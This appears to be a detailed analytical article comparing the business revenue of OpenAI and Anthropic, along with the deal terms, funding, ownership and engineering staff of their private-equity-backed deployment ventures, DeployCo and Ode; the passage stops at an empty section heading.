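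Anthropic's figures include consumers, so they should be compared with OpenAI's $25 billion rather than its $10 billion. The figures also cover different months. OpenAI's was for February and Anthropic's for April, and Anthropic was growing so fast that two months made a big difference.

The third problem, which the companies argued about, is how Anthropic counts sales made through cloud providers. Customers can buy Claude from Anthropic directly or through Amazon and Google's cloud services, which keep part of the price. In April OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, both suggested to the Associated Press that Anthropic's revenue figure was inflated because it ignored the money owed to Amazon and Google, as PBS reported. A company using gross accounting records the full price the customer pays and treats the cloud provider's cut as a cost, while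 a company using net accounting records only what it receives after the cut. Either can be correct, depending on which party is the seller under the contract. Futurum says that Anthropic reports gross, which makes its revenue look larger than that of companies reporting net.

In a hypothetical example, two identical businesses, A and B, each sell $60 million of model access directly in May. Customers also pay a cloud provider $40 million for each company's models, and the provider keeps $10 million of each $40 million. Company A reports gross, so it records revenue of $100 million and a cost of $10 million. Company B reports net and records revenue of $90 million. Multiplying May's revenue by twelve, A announces annualized revenue of $1.2 billion and B announces $1.08 billion.

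Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, told the Associated Press in April that the two companies' total revenues were "likely quite close" and that Anthropic would soon pass OpenAI if it kept growing at the same rate.

Better evidence came on October 26, when Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it sells shares to the American public. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) adds that revenue grew 144% from the first quarter to the second, which implies about $4.7 billion in the first and $11.6 billion in the second. The second-quarter figure comes to about $46 billion a year, so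 the $47 billion that Anthropic claimed in late May fairly described its sales as Anthropic counts them.

These numbers can be used to check what Reuters wrote in March. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue works out to about $19 billion a year, and OpenAI was earning $10 billion a year from businesses at the end of February. Anthropic was therefore ahead if slightly more than half of its revenue came from businesses, as it very probably did. Sacra reports from the amended filing that customers who spent at least $100,000 supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, and few individuals spend that much.

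The cloud providers' cut is unlikely to change the result for the first half of the year. Franzen lists $3.17 billion of expenses for sales, marketing and partnerships over those six months. Amazon and Google surely didn't receive all of that, although some of their cut may appear elsewhere in the accounts. Even if they had received it all, Anthropic would still have about $13 billion, and 74% of that is $9.7 billion. At their February rate, OpenAI's sales to businesses would have come to $5 billion in six months. They would have had to average nearly twice that rate to match Anthropic's.

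This lead was new. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, a figure that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Anthropic's was $4.6 billion. Friar said that businesses supplied about 20% of OpenAI's revenue when she joined in 2024 and 40% by April 2026, so OpenAI's business revenue in 2025 was probably between $2.6 billion and $5.2 billion. Anthropic's business revenue was at most $4.6 billion. The two companies were therefore roughly level among business customers in 2025, and the threefold lead that Andreessen Horowitz's executives gave OpenAI cannot have held across the whole market. Menlo's estimate is possible only if OpenAI's business revenue was near the bottom of that range. Some of the difference may come from ChatGPT subscriptions for office staff, which OpenAI would count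 as business revenue but a survey about spending on models might leave out.

### Programming and growth

Anthropic's lead was clearest in programming. Menlo's mid-2025 survey gave it 42% of the business market for code generation and OpenAI 21%, according to heise's *Changing of the guard*. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts the annualized revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, above $2.5 billion by February 2026. No survey from the spring compares the two companies' shares, but OpenAI's executives conceded the point. In an April memo to staff, Dresser wrote that Anthropic's focus on coding "gave them an early wedge", though she expected OpenAI to benefit as AI spread beyond software developers. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that the first half of the year had been difficult, especially in programming tools, according to Radar Digital's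 *OpenAI forecasts IPO in 2027 with corporate revenue on the rise* (2026).

According to AI Directory, OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one account, last ranked OpenAI above Anthropic in December 2025. OpenRouter's users are mostly programmers, so the ranking is better evidence about them than about businesses in general.

Anthropic was also growing much faster. In the year to April, the share of Ramp's customers that paid Anthropic quadrupled, while OpenAI's share rose by 0.3%. Ramp also found that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. Even so, Kharazian warned in May against treating Anthropic as the definitive leader. Claude had frequent outages and usage limits that spring. Kharazian also thought that OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, did the same tasks more cheaply and that customers could switch to it at almost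 no cost.

The table gives the likely leader on each measure when Reuters published its March story and when OpenAI launched DeployCo.

| Measure | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of paying businesses, Ramp's customers | OpenAI | Anthropic, by 1.5 points |
| Number of paying businesses, large corporations | OpenAI | Probably OpenAI |
| Share of spending on models | Probably Anthropic | Probably Anthropic |
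| Revenue from businesses | Probably Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Programming | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Growth | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Reuters was therefore probably right in March that Anthropic was ahead, but for a different reason than it gave. Although more companies were paying OpenAI, Anthropic's customers were spending more, largely on programming. The May report claimed only strong success and rapid adoption, which every source supports, including Andreessen Horowitz's survey.

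### How the measures had changed by autumn

OpenAI recovered over the summer. Brockman said that its annualized revenue grew 70% in the third quarter and that the part from businesses doubled. Anthropic's revenue rose about 47% from the second quarter to the third, reaching $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The two growth rates are not exactly comparable, because Anthropic's compares whole quarters and OpenAI's compares the annualized rate at two points in time, but the difference is large enough to suggest that OpenAI was growing faster by then.

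Explanations for Anthropic's slowdown mostly concern its products. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data put some customers off its top model, Fable. According to Kitson, Kharazian also blamed those rules, along with Fable's cost. Forlini cites a report by The Information that software engineers were moving to OpenAI's models after a series of price cuts.

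Anthropic probably still earned more from businesses. Its third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year, of which customers spending at least $100,000 would account for about $50 billion if their share was still 74%. Subtracting a fifth for the cloud providers, roughly the proportion in the test above, leaves $40 billion. To match even that, OpenAI's business revenue would have had to double from $10 billion between February and June, then double again in the third quarter. Brockman confirmed the second doubling, but the first would be surprising in a half-year that he called difficult. OpenAI has published no figures that would settle this. It filed confidentially for its own share sale in June, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported, and Forlini expects the public filing in 2027. Businesses clearly matter more to OpenAI now than they did in the spring. Friar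 told investors in August that they brought in more money than consumers, months earlier than OpenAI had predicted.

Anthropic's revenue also depends on fairly few customers. Its five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and about 1,900 customers had each spent at least $1 million over the previous year. Usage-based charges made up 80% of first-half revenue, and the customers paying them were often free to leave because they had made no long-term commitment.

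Ramp's newer data show that shares of AI spending can move quickly, and that a single week's share is a poor guide to which company is winning. Some customers use a Ramp product that tracks what they pay for tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. In the week ending September 25, Anthropic received 51.3% of this spending and OpenAI 44.2%. Four weeks later the shares were 60.5% and 35.1%. Ramp says these customers are not representative of all the AI spending it handles. Price cuts explain part of the swing, since the average price of OpenAI's tokens fell by 42% in those four weeks and Anthropic's by 16%. Kharazian's figures for the whole of October show token spending growing slightly faster at OpenAI, by 2.1% against 0.5%.

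Anthropic's lead has become most doubtful in programming, which matters more than any other kind of work because engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Several accounts describe developers moving toward OpenAI, but none gives both companies' current shares. Customer service rose from 0.8% of that departmental spending in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects companies to use cheaper and faster models for customer service than the ones on which Anthropic built its lead.

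## What private-equity firms were offered, and why some declined

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI offered buyout firms preferred shares with a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%, while Anthropic offered common shares with no guarantee.

Preferred shareholders are paid before common shareholders, who split whatever a company is worth after all earlier claims are paid. Suppose outside investors buy $100 million of preferred shares in a new engineering firm, its founders buy $100 million of common shares, and the firm later sells for $120 million. The outside investors get their $100 million back first, which leaves the founders $20 million. If everyone had held common shares, each side would have received $60 million.

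The protection that ordinary preferred shares offer is limited by the company's own value. If preferred shareholders had invested $100 million in the engineering firm and it sold for $70 million, they would lose $30 million. A guarantee from an outside party can cover that loss, and OpenAI reportedly offered one.

According to a March 23 Reuters report by Vinn and Hu, OpenAI also offered early access to its newest models and a claim ranking ahead of the other partners in the venture. The board seats that Reuters had reported for the four main investors would let them see DeployCo's plans and argue about them, but they could not overrule OpenAI because it had extra votes. Most of the smaller investors were not expected to get seats.

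Anthropic's partners would own the same kind of shares as Anthropic, so each would gain or lose in proportion to its investment. In April, The Next Web again described the offer as ordinary equity with no minimum return, and no later report mentions a guarantee.

### What a 17.5% return means

The reports differ on whether DeployCo's investors get 17.5% once or every year. Vinn and Hu did not give a period. Axios wrote in early May that investors could leave after five years "with a 17.5% gain", which sounds like a single payment. But according to Quartz (2026), the Financial Times had reported in April that the return was annual, and The Next Web and The Decoder read the newspaper's report the same way.

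The difference is billions of dollars. The table shows what investors would be owed after five years on an initial investment of $4 billion.

| Reading of the 17.5% | Calculation | Due after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Paid once | $4 billion × 1.175 | $4.7 billion |
| Annual, simple | $4 billion + (5 × $0.7 billion) | $7.5 billion |
| Annual, compounded | $4 billion × 1.175⁵ | $8.96 billion |

The evidence better supports reading the 17.5% return as annual. The Financial Times, which had the most detailed account of the terms, supports this reading, although the outlets that repeated its account add no independent confirmation. A single gain of 17.5% over five years is only about 3.3% a year, yet Vinn and Hu's sources called the return "significantly higher than typical preferred instruments", which investors normally compare by annual rate. Buyout firms are unlikely to have considered 3.3%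 generous, since one of TPG's lending funds returned 9.9% in a year, according to the firm's August earnings call.

None of the reports establishes whether the return compounds, so the total could be $7.5 billion with simple interest or $8.96 billion with compounding. It would be lower if the investors paid in gradually. If they paid $800 million at the start of each of the five years, they would be due about $6.1 billion with simple interest or $6.7 billion with compounding.

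OpenAI would have to make up any shortfall. If the investors' shares were worth $6 billion after five years, it would owe them $1.5 billion if the guaranteed return is simple, or almost $3 billion if it compounds annually. If the shares were worth more than $9 billion, it would owe nothing. The Next Web put OpenAI's exposure at up to $700 million a year, which is 17.5% of $4 billion and covers only the return. If DeployCo failed completely and the guarantee also protected the original investment, OpenAI would owe the investors their $4 billion as well.

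The guarantee's value therefore depends on OpenAI's ability to pay. The Next Web reported that the company expected to lose about $14 billion in 2026. However, OpenAI had raised $110 billion in February.

Neither OpenAI nor its lead investor, TPG, has publicly confirmed the guarantee. OpenAI left it out of the launch announcement, and TPG declined to comment, according to Private Equity Wire's *TPG frames OpenAI partnership as standard operating model for PE firm*. Private Equity Wire's earlier *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5bn to PE-linked venture* described 17.5% as a "targeted minimum annual return". A target would be much weaker than a guarantee, because nobody owes investors anything if the venture misses it. But Axios, and separately Vinn and Hu, reported from their own sources that the return was guaranteed.

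OpenAI promised a lot for $4 billion. At its February valuation of $730 billion, it could have raised the same sum by selling about half a percent of itself, without guaranteeing anyone anything. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI wanted the buyout firms mainly for their customers, which is probably right. If so, the case for the deal depends on whether such firms can deliver customers.

### Access to portfolio companies

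OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted buyout firms to introduce them to portfolio companies, but at least two firms turned down both ventures. Vinn and Hu report that these firms cited concerns about the partnerships' economics, flexibility and profits.

One of them was Thoma Bravo, among the largest buyout firms that specialize in software. Its managing partner Orlando Bravo led the internal discussions and questioned how profitable the ventures would be in the long run, according to a person familiar with the decision. Bravo also pointed out that many of the firm's companies were already using AI tools. Other private-equity investors told Reuters that large buyout firms could deal directly with OpenAI and Anthropic without investing.

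Thoma Bravo's own dealings support that objection. Seth Boro, another managing partner, called the firm "model agnostic" in a May interview posted by Thoma Bravo (2026), and said it had relationships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Constellation Research's *LLM giants just love private equity partnerships* (2026) also describes Thoma Bravo's partnership with Google to help its portfolio companies build AI products. Thoma Bravo was therefore willing to work with AI companies but didn't want to own part of these two ventures.

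Its refusal is weaker evidence about firms that own other kinds of business. A software company employs programmers who can connect a model to its products, but a plumbing wholesaler with one IT person cannot do much with direct access to OpenAI.

The best answer to the objection is that TPG joined even though it already owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and had close contact with both. On the August call, its president, Todd Sisitsky, said there was a "tremendous disconnect" between the supply of and demand for forward deployed engineers (TPG, 2026). If he is right, a buyout firm can have all the access to models it wants and still be short of people to install them. Investing in DeployCo might help, although no report describes a right for investors to be served before other customers.

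The investors in Anthropic's venture gave similar reasons in the joint announcement, which GIC (2026) also published. Patrick Healy, chief executive of Hellman & Friedman, called the near-term value to the firm's portfolio companies "substantial". Marc Nachmann of Goldman Sachs said the venture would help companies in the bank's asset-management business adopt AI faster, and called it a compelling investment for clients. Both expected their firms to benefit in two ways, as owners of the venture and as owners of its customers, though investors are bound to praise a deal when they announce it.

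There is some evidence that the introductions work, since by August DeployCo was working with Conservice, a TPG company that manages utility bills. But the Chinese journalist 赵, in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, relayed a July Wall Street Journal report that DeployCo was still choosing its first customers and would favor companies that had long worked with OpenAI. OpenAI did not need a buyout firm's introduction to those companies.

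### Customers who find it hard to switch

Vinn and Hu reported that the partnerships would also encourage "customer stickiness at scale", which benefits the supplier but is a risk for the customer. That risk may partly explain two of the concerns Reuters heard, about flexibility and the economics of the deals. A buyout firm plans to sell each company within a few years, and the next owner might not want a business that depends on one AI supplier, especially if a rival's model has become cheaper or better. Constellation Research also criticized most such deals for standardizing on one family of models, and cited IBM's argument that companies will need a mix. IBM has its own AI products to sell, but the past year's movement of customers between Anthropic and OpenAI makes the advice look sensible.

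David Trujillo, a partner at TPG, said in a Bloomberg Television interview that the arrangement with OpenAI was not exclusive and that TPG's companies could use other AI providers, according to Private Equity Wire. That should reassure the companies' managers. It also weakens OpenAI's case for paying so much, since a company that is free to leave will stay only if the system works well or would be expensive to replace.

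### Costs and the planned share sales

OpenAI and Anthropic had a financial reason to set up separate companies because both planned to go public, which Axios thought could happen as early as the fall. Reuters' sources expected a joint venture to help by absorbing the early cost of sending out engineers and by reporting its results separately.

When costs move to a joint venture, its investors fund them, and they lose their money if customers never pay enough to cover the engineers' salaries. Bravo's question about long-term profits is about this risk. A guarantee addresses the risk for DeployCo's investors, at least for five years, by shifting much of it back to OpenAI.

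The accounting benefit is also smaller for OpenAI than Reuters' sources implied. Under American accounting rules, a parent company normally includes all the revenue and costs of a subsidiary it controls in its own accounts, then shows separately how much of the profit or loss belongs to outside shareholders. OpenAI controls DeployCo, so it would normally have to include DeployCo's costs. Anthropic has only a minority stake in its venture and would normally report just its share of the profit or loss. The argument about costs therefore applies much better to Anthropic's venture, although OpenAI could still report DeployCo's figures on a separate line.

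Anthropic also needed orderly accounts first, because it published its filing in October. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that OpenAI was still raising money privately in November.

It is still unclear whether the ventures will make money. In March, a source familiar with OpenAI's financial plans told Reuters that the company's venture should become profitable by charging to install AI systems, taking a share of the revenue from products it developed and deployed, and co-owning new products. Eight months later, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*, the AI companies and buyout firms were still working out how to charge clients and hire enough engineers. This shows that profitability was a fair question to raise, but it does not prove Bravo right, since new companies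 often take longer than that to settle their prices.

Some of the private-equity investors who spoke to Reuters suspected that other firms were joining for appearances. Buyout firms were under pressure from their own investors to show a clear plan for AI, and the value of their software companies had fallen. These critics thought the ventures might bring little new revenue, and that any large gains would depend on board seats and other terms reserved for lead partners. If they were right, the long list of smaller investors in DeployCo is weak evidence that the business is good. The guaranteed return weakens that evidence further, since an investor can accept it without believing that DeployCo will do well.

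### What OpenAI's better terms show

OpenAI's terms were safer than Anthropic's, but not better for every investor. Axios reported at the launch that DeployCo investors' profits were also capped. The level of the cap is not public.

The table compares common and preferred shares for an investor who puts $100 million into a venture for five years. The preferred shares carry a guaranteed simple return of 17.5% a year and a $300 million cap on the total payout, which is invented for this example.

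| Value of the investor's shares after five years | Payout on common shares | Payout on guaranteed and capped shares | Paid by the guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $60 million | $187.5 million | $127.5 million |
| $150 million | $150 million | $187.5 million | $37.5 million |
| $250 million | $250 million | $250 million | Nothing |
| $400 million | $400 million | $300 million | Nothing |

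An investor who expected the last outcome would prefer common shares, since the remaining $100 million would presumably go to OpenAI as majority owner. Because their profits are capped, the financial investors would probably capture less than usual if DeployCo succeeded spectacularly. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) warned that they would capture more, but its comparison of the stake to a "capped, fixed-yield instrument" is more accurate.

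OpenAI may have offered the guarantee partly to outbid Anthropic, but it had less need to do so if buyout firms still thought in March that they could join both ventures. Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's talks had begun several months before mid-March, so some firms probably had Anthropic's proposal to compare with OpenAI's. The same article said it was unclear whether either deal would require exclusivity, though that sounded unlikely. Axios did not report until May that shareholders in one venture could not invest in the other.

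OpenAI may also have had more trouble attracting investors. It wanted about $4 billion when Anthropic was reportedly seeking around $1 billion, and it offered investors little control over an unproven business. Anthropic's stronger growth among business customers probably added to the difficulty. Still, the firms Reuters identified had declined both ventures, which suggests they doubted this kind of business more than OpenAI itself.

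Blackstone had an extra reason to accept common shares from Anthropic. It already held about $1 billion of Anthropic's own stock, according to The Next Web, so it would gain from higher sales of Claude even if the venture made little money. But TPG had a similar interest in OpenAI and still got a guarantee.

TPG's usual way of investing offers a simpler explanation. On its May 1 earnings call, ten days before DeployCo's launch, TPG (2026) told shareholders that about two-thirds of the investments in its two latest main buyout funds were corporate partnerships or units bought from larger companies, with "meaningful downside protections". Several included put rights, which let an investor sell its shares back on agreed terms, and some had minimum returns. A right to leave DeployCo after five years with a guaranteed gain closely resembles these terms. Trujillo also said the OpenAI deal fitted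 TPG's normal approach to partnerships, and Sisitsky later praised "the structure of the investment" as well as its merits. TPG was putting in the most money, so it had the bargaining power to ask for familiar terms.

OpenAI therefore most likely offered investors the safety of a guaranteed return in exchange for keeping control and the largest potential gains. Anthropic and its partners shared control, gains and risk. Competition may still have pushed OpenAI's guaranteed return higher.

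The Next Web suggested in April that Anthropic's refusal to guarantee a return might reflect greater confidence in its venture, but one could as easily argue the reverse. A guarantee costs nothing if the venture does well, so a company that expects success can afford to give one and has good reason to want a cap on what investors earn. The article also suggested that a company founded around AI safety would be uncomfortable protecting investors this way, but it cited nobody at Anthropic saying so.

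The guarantee may make DeployCo's investors less useful to OpenAI as salespeople. Unlike Anthropic's partners, who have a stake in every contract, they get a minimum return if DeployCo does badly and a capped return if it does very well, so another contract affects their payout only when results fall in between.

The fees matter less to a buyout firm than the health of the companies it owns. Suppose a firm owns all of a plumbing wholesaler and 5% of an AI venture, and the wholesaler pays the venture $1 million for a system. The venture makes $200,000 in profit on the sale, and the buyout firm's share of that is $10,000. If the system doesn't work, the wholesaler has wasted $1 million, and the $10,000 barely reduces the buyout firm's loss. The firm therefore has good reason to introduce the venture's engineers to the wholesaler's managers, but very little reason to make the managers buy.

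## How the two ventures compare in money, engineers and reach

According to press reports, backers agreed to provide $4 billion to DeployCo and $1.5 billion to Anthropic's venture, which makes DeployCo a little under three times as big. The reports also gave figures of $10 billion and $14 billion for DeployCo, but these aren't comparable with Anthropic's $1.5 billion. Using the $14 billion figure would make DeployCo seem more than nine times as big.

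### DeployCo's three figures

When investors buy new shares in a company, the price they pay also implies a value for the existing shares. Suppose the owner of a repair shop holds all 100 of its shares, and an investor pays $400,000 for 40 new ones. At that price of $10,000 a share, the owner's 100 shares are worth $1 million. This is the pre-money valuation, the value of the shop before the investor's money arrives. Adding the $400,000 gives a post-money valuation of $1.4 million, although the shop has gained only $400,000 to spend.

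The $14 billion in Axios' headline combines $4 billion from new investors with $10 billion that nobody paid. DeployCo can use the $4 billion to hire engineers and buy companies. The $10 billion is the agreed value of the part of DeployCo that the new investors did not buy.

Chowdhry (2026), in *OpenAI Reportedly Secures Over $4 Billion For New Joint Venture*, relayed a Bloomberg report from May that gave a $10 billion valuation excluding the new money. Some websites nevertheless treated the $10 billion as investment. Value the Markets' *OpenAI Launches The Deployment Company*, for instance, suggested that total investment could reach $10 billion, which no better-sourced report supports. The mistake is easy to make from headlines alone, since MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026) put "$10 Billion AI Deployment Venture" in its headline, though its text correctly separated the new money from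 the valuation.

The valuation is only a rough guide to what DeployCo was worth. The company had barely started hiring when investors agreed to the price, so they were mostly paying for business they expected it to win. The guaranteed return makes their shares worth more than ordinary shares, and the cap on profits makes them worth less, so the price they paid may not be right for OpenAI's own shares.

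### Who promised Anthropic's $1.5 billion

The $1.5 billion is committed capital, so a backer that promised $150 million might pay $20 million this year toward buying a small consulting firm and the rest later. It is unclear how much the backers have paid so far. In October, *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) still described the $1.5 billion as planned investment.

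The $1.5bn figure is not a valuation either. The trade publication Private Banker International called the venture "worth more than $1.5bn", but noted in the same article that the partners had disclosed no valuation. It also relays the Financial Times' breakdown of who promised what, which is the fullest available.

| Backer of Anthropic's venture | Amount promised | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
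| Anthropic | About $300 million | 20% |
| Blackstone | About $300 million | 20% |
| Hellman & Friedman | About $300 million | 20% |
| Goldman Sachs | About $150 million | 10% |
| General Atlantic | About $150 million | 10% |
| Apollo, Leonard Green, GIC, Sequoia and any others | About $300 million (the remainder) | 20% |

Nobody has reported how the firms in the last row divided their part. Anthropic's venture may also have undisclosed backers, since Anthropic and its partners introduced their list of investors with "including".

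SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026) credited the whole $1.5 billion to Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. The amounts it gave for those four total only $1.05 billion, so the other investors must have supplied the rest.

AgentWiki, an online encyclopedia about AI, states that Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs each contributed $300 million. The Goldman figure is almost certainly wrong. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal on May 3, put Goldman's investment at about $150 million, as did the Financial Times' sources. The error probably comes from confusing the three founding partners Anthropic announced, which included Goldman, with the three companies that promised $300 million each, which were Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Anthropic itself.

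### What OpenAI put in

OpenAI's launch announcement gave no figure for its own contribution. The most detailed account comes from the Financial Times, which reported on April 22, before the funding round closed, that OpenAI would put in $500 million at first and could add $1 billion later. Reuters relayed this as a commitment of up to $1.5 billion. The total for Anthropic's venture is also $1.5 billion, but the DeployCo figure is the most that OpenAI alone might contribute.

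OpenAI most likely put in $500 million. Axios reported about that sum in May, and so did OODA Loop, a technology news site, in its summary of a Next Web article about the round's closing. There is no sign that OpenAI has used its option to add the other $1 billion.

OpenAI probably contributed its own shares to DeployCo instead of cash. The Financial Times described the contribution as $500 million "of its equity" and added that DeployCo could use the OpenAI equity it held to acquire technology and intellectual property. The founders of a small engineering firm may be glad to exchange their company for OpenAI shares, but the shares are much less useful for paying salaries.

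Including the parent companies' contributions changes the comparison only slightly:

- Outside investors promised about $4 billion to DeployCo and $1.2 billion to Anthropic's venture, a ratio of 3.3 to 1.
- With the parents' contributions, the totals are about $4.5 billion and $1.5 billion, or 3 to 1.
- If OpenAI paid in shares and Anthropic pays in cash, the ventures have $4 billion and $1.5 billion in money, or 2.7 to 1.

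### Ownership and control

Anthropic promised a fifth of the money for its venture and, according to Axios, received a minority stake. OpenAI supplied about a ninth of DeployCo's resources but kept a majority stake.

OpenAI managed this because DeployCo was valued at $10 billion before the investment and $14 billion after it, so the investors' $4 billion bought about 29% of the company. OpenAI would own the other 71% if nobody else, such as DeployCo's staff, held any shares. That figure is an estimate, because OpenAI has said only that it owns a majority and has control. The investors therefore agreed that OpenAI's contributions besides its $500 million, such as its name, methods and knowledge of coming models, were worth billions of dollars.

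OpenAI does not need its extra votes while it owns most of the company, but it might if DeployCo issues new shares to raise money or pay for acquisitions, which would reduce OpenAI's percentage. If OpenAI's shares carried ten votes each (the real number is not public) and everyone else's carried one, OpenAI could own 30% of the shares and still cast 81% of the votes.

Both sides called their ventures standalone, and Hellman & Friedman used the word again when it announced the name Ode, so the word is weaker evidence about control than the reported stakes. If votes at Ode are proportional to stakes, Anthropic and Blackstone together have 40% and need at least one more investor's support for a majority, while Anthropic and both lead partners have 60%. The voting rules and the full membership of Ode's board are not public. One member is Rodney Zemmel, who heads the Blackstone team that works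 with the firm's portfolio companies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s enterprise venture has bought its second consultancy in four months*.

Control matters most when a project is good for the AI company but bad for the venture. For example, a hospital group might accept an AI system only at a price that loses the venture $5 million, but then spend $20 million a year on the model inside it. OpenAI would collect the model fees and could tell DeployCo to take the job. Anthropic would have to persuade partners who would bear most of the loss and get none of the fees directly. Blackstone might agree because it also owns Anthropic stock, but Hellman & Friedman would need another reason.

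The Next Web reports that Ode's engineers try Claude first but use rivals' models where Claude does not fit, which is some evidence that Ode uses its independence. But using rivals' models in those cases is also sensible consulting practice, and OpenAI might allow DeployCo to do the same.

Anthropic seems willing to co-own another services business. In October, Stanciuc relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic and Hg, a London private-equity firm, plan to start an independent European consultancy with offices in London and Berlin. They expect to launch it by the end of 2026, and its engineers would work with companies Hg owns, among others. Anthropic would invest its own money, and Hg would invest through the funds it manages. Neither firm would comment, and the report didn't include the amounts. If the plan goes ahead, comparing DeployCo with Ode alone will understate what Anthropic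 has put into this kind of business.

### Goldman Sachs on both sides

Goldman Sachs was named as a backer of both ventures, though early lists of investors showed no overlap. On May 4, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI raises $4B for new $10B joint venture* (2026) named six investment firms behind OpenAI's venture and eight behind Anthropic's, with Goldman only on Anthropic's side. It left out most of the 19 investors in OpenAI's venture, and OpenAI's own list a week later included Goldman.

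Goldman's investment in DeployCo is not public, so outsiders can't tell which venture the bank favors. Goldman described Anthropic's venture as an opportunity "for our clients," which suggests that at least some of the $150 million comes from clients whose money it manages. Owning part of both ventures is a reasonable way for those clients to invest in the business without guessing which AI company will win. Goldman can also choose between the two ventures' engineers for the companies in its own portfolio.

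The arrangement could be awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor usually learns things about a company that its competitors would like to know, such as its prices or which customers it is trying to win. Banks have rules to keep such information within one team, and Goldman may have accepted limits on what it can see, but neither venture has described any such limits.

The Next Web reported in August that Blackstone and Apollo, which both back Ode, were discussing whether to join a loan of more than $60 billion that the chipmaker Broadcom was arranging to finance AI chips for Anthropic. If they join, they would also have a reason as lenders to want Anthropic to do well, separate from Ode's profits.

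### Engineers and the firms they came from

Both ventures got their first teams by buying consulting firms. DeployCo's came from Tomoro, a firm of roughly 150 people whose clients included the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the game developer Supercell. On May 21, ten days after OpenAI announced that deal, Anthropic's venture bought Fractional AI, a San Francisco firm that three former colleagues from the data company LiveRamp founded in 2024. Two of the founders now run Ode, Chris Taylor as chief executive and Eddie Siegel as chief technology officer.

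Fractional AI ended its 11-month partnership with OpenAI as part of the deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026). This is the clearest case of one side taking something from the other. The deal became public after DeployCo's launch, so it could have influenced the launch only if OpenAI had known beforehand that its partner was leaving. That would have given OpenAI a reason to secure Tomoro quickly, but nothing in the reporting shows that it knew.

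The purchase also shows that Anthropic's investors contributed more than money. Zemmel told SiliconANGLE that Fractional AI had already worked for companies across Blackstone's portfolio. So Blackstone could judge the engineers by their work before it helped to buy their firm.

Each venture made a second purchase in the summer. On July 8, Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reported that DeployCo had agreed to buy Northslope, a firm whose founders came from Palantir. The deal would give DeployCo "hundreds" of forward deployed engineers in total. Axios did not give Northslope's headcount, and OpenAI did not disclose the price.

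Ode bought Casper Studios in a small deal that CRN's *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* reported in August. Morrison Foerster (2026), the law firm that advised Casper, confirmed it. The State of AI, relaying The Information's original report, described Casper as a four-year-old consultancy with about a dozen technical consultants and clients that included Netflix and Pepsi. Hornstein, in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*, counted this as Ode's first acquisition since its launch, while The Next Web counted it as the second since May. Both counts are correct because the venture bought Fractional AI two months before it took the name Ode.

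Neither venture appears to have announced another purchase by early December. It is unclear whether DeployCo's two deals have closed. Both needed regulators' approval, and Tomoro's law firm, Travers Smith, described the Tomoro deal as still subject to closing conditions. Any summer headcount for DeployCo may therefore include people who had not yet joined.

At the end of July, 赵, citing the Wall Street Journal, again put the number of DeployCo's engineers in the hundreds. Some members of OpenAI's own deployment team were also due to join DeployCo temporarily. That team had grown to more than 100 people under Arnaud Fournier, now DeployCo's chief technology officer.

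Two figures for Ode are more precise, but they disagree. The Next Web reported about 100 engineers before the Casper deal. On August 26, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a Wall Street Journal article that put Ode's senior engineering team at roughly 160. Casper's dozen consultants are too few to explain the difference. Ode was hiring that summer, so the lower figure may have been older. The Journal may also have counted Anthropic engineers who work with Ode.

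DeployCo almost certainly has more engineers than Ode, but "hundreds" is too vague to show how many more. A team of 200 would be only a quarter larger than Ode's was in August, while a team of 500 would be about three times as large. A Blackstone executive compared Ode's staff to special forces rather than an army, and The Next Web reported that more than half of Ode's engineers had founded start-ups. That experience may make up for some of the difference in numbers, but neither venture has published results that would allow a comparison.

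Both teams are small relative to their funding. If each engineer costs $400,000 a year including pay, benefits and overheads, about twice the typical advertised salary for the job, Ode's 160 engineers would cost $64 million a year, and $1.5 billion would cover them for more than 23 years. If DeployCo has 300 engineers, they would cost $120 million a year, and $4 billion would last 33 years even without revenue. The backers must therefore expect to hire far more people or spend heavily on acquisitions, and OpenAI said it would use the money for both. For now, finding suitable engineers is harder than funding them, and The Information reported that the ventures had still not solved this problem in November.

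### How many businesses each venture can reach

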